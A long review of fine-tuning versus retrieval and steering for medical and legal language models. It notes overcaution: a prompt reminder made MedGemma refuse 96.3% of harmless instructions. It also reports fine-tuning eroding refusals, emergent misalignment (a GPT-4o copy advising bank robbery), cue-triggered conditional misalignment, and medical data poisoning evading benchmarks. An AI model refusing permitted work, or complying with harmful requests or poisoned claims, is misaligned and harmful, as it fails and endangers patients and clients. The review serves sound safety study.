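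On assignments held out of training, Tenet met every criterion almost twice as often as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from about 10% to 19%, so roughly four in five of Tenet's documents still failed at least one criterion. On a separate set of 50 contract tasks, the gain was 2 points, or one task.

Scores on legal knowledge barely moved. On the hard questions in one test of professional reasoning in law and finance, Tenet met 36.8% of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Harvey takes this as good news, because the training hadn't damaged what the base model knew. It also means the gains came from how the model worked through the files, and perhaps partly from the software around it. Before any training, Kimi K3's score on another company's test rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran the model in Harvey's own software.

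### Which legal tasks fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning helps most with legal tasks that have many good examples and need little beyond the documents supplied, such as labelling sentences and reviewing contracts. In contract review, training can also improve citations. Harvey fine-tuned an open model, GLM-5.2, to answer set questions about large numbers of documents and cite the passages that support each answer. The company reports that the model beat the strongest competing models by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost. The training rewarded precise citations, and the model also learned to abstain when a question didn't apply to a document.

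Citing a passage in a supplied contract is much easier than recalling a precedent. The model can check the contract, and training can teach it the general habit of pointing to the right clause. For precedents, the model has to learn a separate fact about each case, and the Australian results suggest that it learns these facts reliably only for cases that come up often.

There is strong evidence that SaulLM reasons better about law than its base model, but SaulLM dates from 2024. Today's general models do so well on the kind of short question it was tested on that a law firm would have little reason to fine-tune one for that purpose. A firm might still fine-tune a small model to find the deposit clause in thousands of leases. If a tenant's claim depends on a ruling that other courts have cited only once, the firm needs a case database and a lawyer to read the ruling.

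## How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safe behaviour

The third premise of the case for fine-tuning is that it adds no new faults. Two possible faults are forgetting facts and becoming less cautious. Developers train general chat models to decline dangerous requests, such as one for help falsifying a patient's record, and to tell a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. Further training on medical or legal material can weaken this behaviour even if none of the material is harmful.

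### Why harmless data can erode caution

A training set of 10,000 exam questions and answers contains no refusals, so the training loss stays the same if the model becomes less likely to refuse a dangerous request. The same weights produce both exam answers and refusals, so a change that improves the answers can also make the model refuse less reliably. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this weakening as a form of forgetting.

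Refusals may be especially easy for fine-tuning to weaken. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) points to evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Those tokens matter because a model that starts with "Here are" instead of "I'm sorry" will probably go on to help. In a hypothetical case, a model opens with an apology for 98% of dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers lowers this to 80%. The model now helps with 20% of dangerous requests instead of 2%, though it may be just as able to recognise danger as before.

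Fine-tuning could similarly make a model less likely to advise emergency care. In an exam question about chest pain, the correct answer is the most likely diagnosis, and calling an ambulance earns no credit. A model tuned on such questions might learn to name the diagnosis without telling the user to seek help. This is an inference, because most of the experiments count refusals, which are easier to score than this kind of advice.

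Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safe behaviour. They trained two chat models for one pass through either Alpaca or Dolly, two similar instruction datasets, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating.

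| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data only partly restored the model's safety. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 of these examples reduced its rate of harmful responses to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 gave a similar rate of 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

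Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safe behaviour more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken it the most. Treatment plans and contract summaries are often written as lists, so developers of medical or legal models may have many such examples.

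### Recent tests of medical and legal training

Newer tests on medical and legal data have found smaller effects. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to train small chat models on either medical exam and research questions or legal tasks such as finding clauses in contracts, then tested them with 200 harmful requests.

| Share of harmful requests not refused | Before | After medical training | After legal training |
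|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% |

A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. The legal data involved finding clauses, so its small effect may not hold for training on the kind of legal advice a tenant would ask for.

The first version of the study reported that Llama did not refuse 70.2% of requests after legal training. The scoring program searched for refusal phrases such as "I can't" but missed those written with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this error lowered the figure to 10.2%. The program still counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if the reply is irrelevant.

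Paramkusham also tried to protect the models by mixing in conversations from a public dataset on helpful and harmless conduct. After medical training, this raised the share of requests that Gemma did not refuse by a further 44.7 percentage points. Most replies in that dataset were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they taught the model to comply. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Three such runs on financial data gave 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

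*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm. An AI judge decided whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The medical models broke them 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models did better, while OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 did worse. MedGemma did worse with 4 billion weights and better with 27 billion.

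Medical training therefore has no consistent effect on results in this test. However, the open-weight models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, which left little safe behaviour for training to weaken. The test also includes debatable instructions, such as one to immediately increase the oxygen supply on a life support machine, which could be right in an emergency.

### Harmful medical requests and repair

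A medical model may also lack caution because nobody trained it to be cautious. For *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,800 harmful medical requests with the help of two language models. One request was for ways a doctor could manipulate a patient into agreeing to unnecessary surgery. Twenty-five doctors reviewed samples of the requests and judged that 91% broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles.

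The researchers used half of the requests for testing and had GPT-3.5 score each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On the test requests written by GPT-4, which contained more medical jargon, the medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98. Each was more compliant than the Llama 2 chat model of the same size.

The medical models, including Meditron and MedAlpaca, came from versions of Llama and Llama 2 that had received no safety training, whereas Meta had trained the chat models to refuse. That gap therefore doesn't show that medical training made the models less cautious. A fair test would start from a model that already refuses, as Paramkusham's did.

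Han and colleagues then used LoRA to train three of the medical models on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. For the requests written by GPT-4, the table compares each model's original gap with the fall in its score after this training.

| Model | Gap from Llama 2 chat model | Fall after 900 general examples | Fall after 900 medical examples | Fall after all 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
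| MedAlpaca 7B | 1.66 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| MedAlpaca 13B | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 1.97 | 1.57 | 1.99 | 1.95 |

The full set of examples closed nearly the whole gap in all three models. This may overstate their effect, because the same two language models generated both the medical training examples and the test requests. But general examples, on topics such as kidnapping, also made the models more likely to refuse medical requests, so the models learned more than the wording of the test.

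The models scored about as well on medical exams after the safety training. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which proposes training models from written safety policies, reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning for safety reduced medical and legal ability more than its own method did. Exam scores also don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse reasonable questions. MedSafetyBench doesn't either, because refusing is always the best response on that test. A model that had learned to refuse a patient's request for help reducing a dose of alprazolam would lose no points.

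### Bad advice that affects other subjects

Training on wrong answers can change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave the copies 44 prompts on various subjects. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money.

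This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on each set of wrong advice produced such responses, but training on correct advice did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. About ten of the 44 test prompts concerned health, so the prompts were less clearly unrelated to the training for the copies trained on bad health advice.

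"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give harmful advice, so when a model is fine-tuned on wrong answers, becoming more like that character lowers the loss, but it also affects the model's replies on other subjects. As evidence, the paper reports a pattern of internal activity that was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters and became stronger after training on wrong advice. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tuned copies suppressed the misalignment.

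Rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning vary widely between studies. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four of its main models, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. The effect also depends on the format of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing the advice-seeking or chat format but keeping the content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. If the same holds for ordinary medical data, errors in training examples written as replies to patients would be riskier than errors in exam questions.

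The behaviour was easy to reverse in one case. Wang and colleagues retrained a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level after 180 steps. The researchers did not try this on the copies trained on bad medical or legal advice.

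### Deliberately bad data and ordinary errors

The wrong answers in these experiments differ from most mistakes in medical and legal files. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a typical set, in which the wrong answers confidently recommend something dangerous, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor. Ordinary errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or an outdated limitation period, don't all make the advice more harmful.

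Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on flawed human-written material, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. Misaligned answers stayed below 1% unless the model had also become incoherent, and training on good human-written material had nearly the same effect. This is reassuring, though none of the material was specifically medical or legal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a conflicting finding that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined towards malice.

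*Knowingly Wrong* proposes that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. If so, even honest mistakes in the training data could cause misalignment when the model already knows the right answers. A hospital that trains a current model on its 2019 guidelines might be training it against its beliefs without intending any harm, although no experiment has tested that case.

Researchers disagree about how much bad data it takes to weaken a model's safe behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong health and legal answers, and saw a noticeable moral effect only when more than 75% were wrong. Their paper is unreliable on smaller shares of wrong answers, because they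 report in the abstract that 10–25% badly damaged performance on questions in the same field but call the effect insignificant in the results section.

### Misinformation that standard tests miss

False statements in training data can make a model harmful without making it malicious. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a popular dataset for training language models. According to a US government summary of the study (PSNet, 2025), even a small amount of misinformation was enough to produce models that could endanger patients. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

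Benchmarks can miss such contamination because they test a fixed selection of facts. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions. If the misinformation caused a model to get five more of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is easily mistaken for chance. A patient who asked about one of the affected treatments could still get dangerous advice.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs interact. If the graph links the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen to bleeding, the check could flag an answer describing that combination as safe. The check would miss errors about relationships that aren't in the graph.

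The experiment concerned the huge collections of web text used to train general models, but specialised models often learn from similar sources. Most of SaulLM's legal text came from web pages. The classifier for the German medical models selected pages that were about medicine without checking whether their claims were true.

### Checking the data and retesting the model

Experts can't find rare falsehoods by reading a random sample of the training data. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one contaminated document is:

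chance of detection = 1 − (1 − contaminated share)ⁿ

If one document in 1,000 is contaminated, a reviewer who reads 300 has only a 26% chance of seeing one. For large collections, recording where each document came from and leaving out sources that nobody has vetted is therefore more practical. Experts can check a set of a few thousand question-and-answer pairs in full. Developers with access to a model's internal activity may also get an early warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the pattern linked to malicious characters rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

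After training, the developer needs to give the base model and the tuned one the same requests. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 short patient questions that covers dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis and three other risks. A model that handled all 466 safely could still fail on up to about 0.6% of similar questions, at the 95% confidence level. Because repeated training runs can differ so much, the developer has to test the copy that patients will use, not an earlier one. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, which would have exposed the problem with curly apostrophes.

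Mixing ordinary material into harmful training data seems to reduce misalignment, but tests that use only general questions can miss what remains. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) combined bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, the two models tested showed negligible misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of safe recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient behaved well on general questions but became misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. A hospital that trained a model on discharge letters would therefore need to test it on prompts that look like discharge letters.

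The tests also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful ones. When Nakao and Takemoto changed MedGemma 4B's prompt to include a reminder to be responsible, the share of harmless instructions it refused rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

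## Fine-tuning compared with retrieval and other methods that leave the weights alone

The fourth premise of the case for fine-tuning is that no other method does as well. The main alternative is retrieval, which gives the model documents that the operator can keep current and the reader can check. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes legal knowledge stored in weights as "stale on arrival" because laws keep changing.

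### How retrieval fails

Retrieval can go wrong at several points. The search may find the wrong document, the model may misread the right one, or it may cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checked each step separately. It used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without the 16 top-ranked passages, and 18 medical students and doctors judged the passages and answers.

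Only 21.8% of the passages the search returned contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. The models also chose poorly among the passages, and fewer than half of those they cited were relevant. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

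With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. These drops are small, and the judges agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. The omissions are more informative. Retrieval raised Llama's coverage of essential facts from 51.9% to 57.1% when the search found the evidence and Llama cited it, but lowered coverage from 46.7% to 39.4% when the search missed the evidence. So if a search about a patient on warfarin returned only studies of ibuprofen doses, a model could leave out a bleeding warning it would otherwise have given.

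### A direct comparison on medical exam questions

Buskila (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The study tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, the medical model made from it, each with and without retrieval. Both were compressed versions that can run on modest local hardware. For retrieval, the software added as many as three passages to the prompt from explanations written for another exam set, MedMCQA. Each of the four set-ups answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions three times, and the majority answer counted.

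| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning added 6.8 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Retrieval raised Gemma's score by 0.9 points and lowered MedGemma's by 1.9, and either change could be due to chance. Gemma with retrieval still scored lower than MedGemma without it.

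Retrieval had a small net effect but changed many individual answers. With the passages, Gemma got 156 questions right that it had got wrong without them, and 145 wrong that it had got right. MedGemma gained 124 and lost 148. Some of these changes may come from the altered prompt rather than the content of the passages, since rewording alone can change whether a model answers correctly.

Buskila concludes that, for small models that run locally, a medical model is more reliable than a retrieval system. That holds for the four set-ups tested, but the conditions favoured fine-tuning. MedGemma had already been trained on practice questions from MedQA itself and many more from MedMCQA. The retrieved explanations also came from MedMCQA, so they probably added little to what MedGemma had learned in training.

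### How far the corpus and the exam format explain the result

A better collection of documents does help. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from medical textbooks on the same 1,273 questions. The medical model Med42 8B got 55.5% right without retrieval and 60.5% with the best retrieval set-up. The researchers picked that set-up from many by its score on the test questions, which inflates the gain somewhat, but 5 points is still too large a gain to attribute to chance.

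The way they divided the textbooks also mattered. In early trials, fixed-length pieces gave no improvement over the model alone. Retrieval helped once the pieces followed the books' sections and ended at full stops. Buskila had cut the explanations into fixed-length pieces, so retrieval might have done better there if the text had been prepared differently.

However, Med42 did almost as well without documents when prompted to reason step by step, scoring 59.7%. Adding textbook passages to this prompt raised its score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But the best retrieval set-up finished the exam almost four times as fast as step-by-step reasoning.

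This suggests that the exam format also limits what retrieval can add. A licensing question describes a patient in detail and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The necessary facts are in standard textbooks, and the hard part is combining the findings. Searching and reasoning in several steps may suit such questions better than a single search. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), ordinary retrieval gave four medically tuned models no significant gain, while a multi-step method raised their average accuracy from 67% to 75%.

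Kim and colleagues also built an improved retrieval system that searched with the model's own draft reasoning instead of the question and filtered out irrelevant passages. On five sets of exam questions, ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models they tested. The improved system did better than ordinary retrieval for all nine, but the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 27B, were still most accurate with no documents. MedGemma 27B benefited about as much as general models of similar accuracy, so medical training had not made retrieval redundant.

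Retrieval helped more on real cases with no answer options. On 2,019 dermatology records, ordinary retrieval raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B ranked a documented diagnosis first by 8.2 percentage points, and the improved system raised it by 10.5. But the benchmarks and records leave out the situations that most call for retrieval, where the answer depends on something a model can't have learned in training, such as a guideline published last month or a hospital's own protocol.

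### Citing tenancy law

An experiment in law had nearly the opposite result to Buskila's. In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5 7B could cite the right provision of Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act or its main regulation. A typical question is how much notice a landlord must give before entering a home. An answer earned 1 point for the right section and subsection, and half a point for the right section alone.

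| Method | Average score | Citations to provisions that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.15 | 15% |
| Retrieval | 0.44 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 0.48 | 0% |

The fine-tuned model learned what a citation looks like but often recalled the wrong section. Retrieval nearly tripled the score. The zeros in the last column result from the design, because the model could cite only provisions that the search had supplied, all of which exist. The test had 27 questions, so the combined method's lead over retrieval alone amounts to about one question. Asaria and colleagues also used those same questions to choose the best settings. These limitations are less likely to explain the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval, which is much larger.

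The two experiments tested different things. Exam practice can improve how a model weighs symptoms, but section numbers are arbitrary, so a model has to memorise them or look them up. With only 1,473 training examples, the fine-tuned model memorised few section numbers. Fine-tuning did about as well as search in the Australian citation study, where the models had about 54,000 training examples.

The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim. Fine-tuning can do better than retrieval for a small model when the training questions are similar to the ones it will be asked. Retrieval does better when an answer depends on the exact text of a source, and it is more practical when that text keeps changing.

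### Hallucinations in eight legal retrieval systems

However, retrieval doesn't make legal answers reliable. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems, each pairing one of four answering models with either keyword search or semantic search, which matches passages by meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, meaning a claim that neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported.

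| Answering model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, semantic | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

The choice of answering model matters a great deal, but no model was best throughout. GPT-5 had the lowest or joint lowest hallucination rate with keyword search, but did worse than GPT-4 and Mixtral with semantic search. Longer answers also have more chances to include a hallucinated claim. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer and hallucinated 1.5% of them, while Mixtral with semantic search made 6 and hallucinated 4.7%. Yet the two had similar shares of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Most such answers contained only one.

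Differences between the models probably don't fully explain the widest gap in their results, which was on the civil code with keyword search. Das and colleagues report in their benchmark paper that the search found about 65% of the needed information for Llama and Mixtral but 90% for the two GPT models, though the search step should have been the same for all four. With semantic search, the figure was close to 80% for every model, so those results better show the effect of the answering model.

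Questions with a false premise caused particular trouble, and finding the right article doesn't help if the model accepts the premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't require. The benchmark has only 13 such questions, but a legal expert wrote another 142 questions of various kinds as a check, including 26 with a false premise about the GDPR. All six systems tested on these questions hallucinated more often on those 26 than on general research questions about the GDPR. Their rates on the 26 ranged from 11.5% for GPT-4 with semantic search to 53.9% for Llama with keyword search.

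Das and colleagues also compared questions written as if by legal experts, civil officers and citizens. They conclude that non-experts' questions are harder for these systems, but their figures give only limited support for this. Llama with keyword search hallucinated in 80% of its answers to citizens about the civil code and 26% of its answers to experts. But across both bodies of law, citizens' questions had a lower hallucination rate than experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons. An AI model wrote the questions, and those for citizens mostly ask for simple facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Real tenants who leave out important details might get worse answers.

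The expert's questions also changed the ranking. GPT-5 with keyword search went from hallucinating in 8.3% to 33.8% of answers about the civil code, while GPT-4 with semantic search had the lowest rates on both bodies of law, at 4.2% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues also report that GPT-5 contradicted the evidence less often than GPT-4, but this finding relies on an automatic checker that, in their earlier tests, caught only 9 of 31 contradictions a legal expert had identified.

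### Checking whether a judgment supports a claim

Newer models are better at this kind of checking, but they still tend to accept claims a source doesn't address. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what a case decided. An AI model wrote accurate claims from 85 decisions, then altered them either to contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome, or to add something the decision didn't mention, such as a precedent. The seven models saw the full decision and had to label each claim as supported, refuted or not found.

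Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. Llama accepted 48.8% of these unaddressed claims, while Gemini accepted 3.7%. Invented references to plausible precedents were the hardest to detect.

Some of the labels are debatable. One decision mentioned a violation of a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone. That is what the section covers, but Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the decision doesn't use those words. Gemini may also have scored higher because it helped build the test, by extracting the real notes that served as models for the claims.

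Only eight claims misled all seven models. A law firm could therefore have two or three different models check each citation and send any citation they disagree on to a lawyer, without fine-tuning any of the models.

### Steering a model while it answers

Another way to leave the weights alone is to adjust the model's internal activity as it answers, which researchers call inference-time steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, or activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to those of one layer:

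new activations = original activations + α × v

v = average of (activations for a right answer − activations for a wrong answer)

The developer calculates v from example questions with known answers, and α sets how strongly to apply it. Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, made three such lists, for questions about triage, medical literature and advice to patients, and used a small classifier to choose which one to apply. They tested nine models on 216 true-or-false medical questions, and the table shows four of the models.

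| Model | Accuracy before and after steering | Error rate on safety-critical questions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 79% → 84% | 18% → 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (general) | 77% → 82% | 21% → 13% |
| PubMedBERT (medical, 2021) | 81% → 85% | 14% → 9% |
| BioGPT (medical, 2022) | 78% → 83% | 17% → 11% |

All nine models gained 3 to 5 points. Adding random numbers instead of v had almost no effect, which suggests that the direction of the change matters. An α of 1 worked best, and 1.5 did slightly worse.

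Ray and colleagues see this as evidence against the "specialisation fallacy", the belief that medical models are inherently better at clinical questions, but their results don't fully support that conclusion. PubMedBERT was slightly ahead of Gemma 3 27B, a far larger and newer model, both before and after steering. None of the medical models was a recent one like MedGemma. With 216 questions, a gain of 5 percentage points is about 11 more right answers, and all nine models answered the same questions. The timing figures are also inconsistent, since steering makes answers 7–9% slower according to the text but faster according to the table.

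Steering also needs labelled medical examples, in this case 200 for each kind of question. A fairer comparison would use those examples to fine-tune the same general model with LoRA and see which version did better. However, the developer can switch steering off or adjust its strength without retraining the model. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't apply it.

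### Fine-tuning the parts of a retrieval system

Fine-tuning and retrieval can also work together, and sometimes the search model benefits more from training than the model that writes the answer. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the search model raised the chance of finding the right passage in the top ten results from 19% to 91% for questions about Australian law, and from 26% to 73% for financial regulations. For the financial regulations, though, keyword search reached 68% with no training and an existing general search model reached 72%, so both are worth trying before fine-tuning a search model.

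Fine-tuning the search model in the Uzbek legal question-answering system raised the share of questions with the right provision among the top five results from 87.6% to 91.6%. The developers also tried to fine-tune the answering model but gave up. Removing the retrieved provisions would have shortened the training examples, but it would also have taught the model to answer without sources. They recommend switching to a stronger general model rather than fine-tuning the answering model.

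Kim and colleagues built the filter in their improved system by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 passages that their experts had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. Its F1 score for recognising relevant passages was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o without such training. A small specialised model can therefore do better than a much larger general one at a narrow step. Even with this filter, 36.3% of the passages that the improved system cited in a test on new cases were irrelevant.

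Training the answering model to use its sources can help if the model is very small. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on questions about Bangladeshi law. The training examples supplied the relevant provision, often among similar but irrelevant ones, in the format a search system would use. Before fine-tuning, the models often cited Indian law instead when they were given no documents. The table gives scores on the English version of the 100-question 2022 bar exam. A question counted as right only if the model answered it correctly in all three runs.

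| Model size | Untuned, no retrieval | Untuned, retrieval | Tuned, no retrieval | Tuned, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion weights | 7 | 2 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 billion weights | 18 | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| 4 billion weights | 32 | 46 | 23 | 45 |

The smallest model scored lower with documents than without them before tuning, but 12 points higher with them afterwards, so it had learned to use them. Part of its overall improvement probably came from answering more consistently and in the required form. The largest of the three models could already use the documents, and tuning lowered its score without documents by 9 points. Tuning also had a benefit unrelated to legal knowledge. The untuned models answered 44–53% of the Bangla questions mostly in English, and tuning reduced that share to below 1% for all three.

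When the search in a combined system finds nothing relevant, the model should also decline to answer or make clear that it is answering from memory. Fine-tuning can teach this kind of behavior, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues' model and Harvey's contract-review model. Neither Mahadi and colleagues nor Asaria and colleagues measured abstention. A hospital or law firm building such a system would need to include unanswerable questions in both its training examples and its tests.

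## Specialised products compared with the strongest general models

Hospitals and law firms usually buy a finished product rather than a model, and the seller rarely discloses how the product works. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) notes that two leading legal research companies published few details about their models and no test results.

Comparing OpenEvidence, a free AI search tool for doctors, with general models can help a hospital decide what to use, but it can't show what fine-tuning contributed. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) calls OpenEvidence a language model trained on medical literature. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of early evaluations, describes it as retrieval from selected sources. In a press release, the company says that a "conductor" model passes each question to the most relevant of several sub-specialist models. All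 three descriptions could be true, but they don't reveal which base models the company uses or what any further training added.

### General models ahead in a study at NYU

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a product of Wolters Kluwer Health, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes three sets of questions:

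- **MedQA:** 500 multiple-choice questions testing medical knowledge.
- **HealthBench:** 500 questions based on conversations, from a benchmark that OpenAI released.
- **Real clinical questions:** 100 queries that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT.

According to Spichak, a panel of three AI models assessed the answers on the two public benchmarks. Twelve doctors assessed the answers to the real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of the doctors rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety.

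The general models beat both products on all three sets. On the NYU doctors' questions, OpenEvidence only tied with Google's AI-generated search results. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak these questions were the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, also thought such ratings would favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational.

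### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence's main objection was that the general models may have been trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, says OpenEvidence chose not to train on them. That risk of contamination is a good reason to give little weight to the results on those two benchmarks, but it can't explain the results on the NYU doctors' questions, which were not public.

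The company also pointed out that the researchers had added those questions late, which Kucharski confirmed in *Benchmark bickering* by checking the published peer reviews. A reviewer had objected that the same institutions and methods shaped both the benchmarks and the models, so the researchers added a test of their own. Peer review should work this way, so the late addition doesn't count against the result.

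Wolters Kluwer's criticism of the new questions is stronger. It called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, because the researchers had published their grading criteria and some sample questions but not the full set. It also said the study lacked a rigorous standard for what counted as a right answer. Another weakness is that all the questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask a GPT system.

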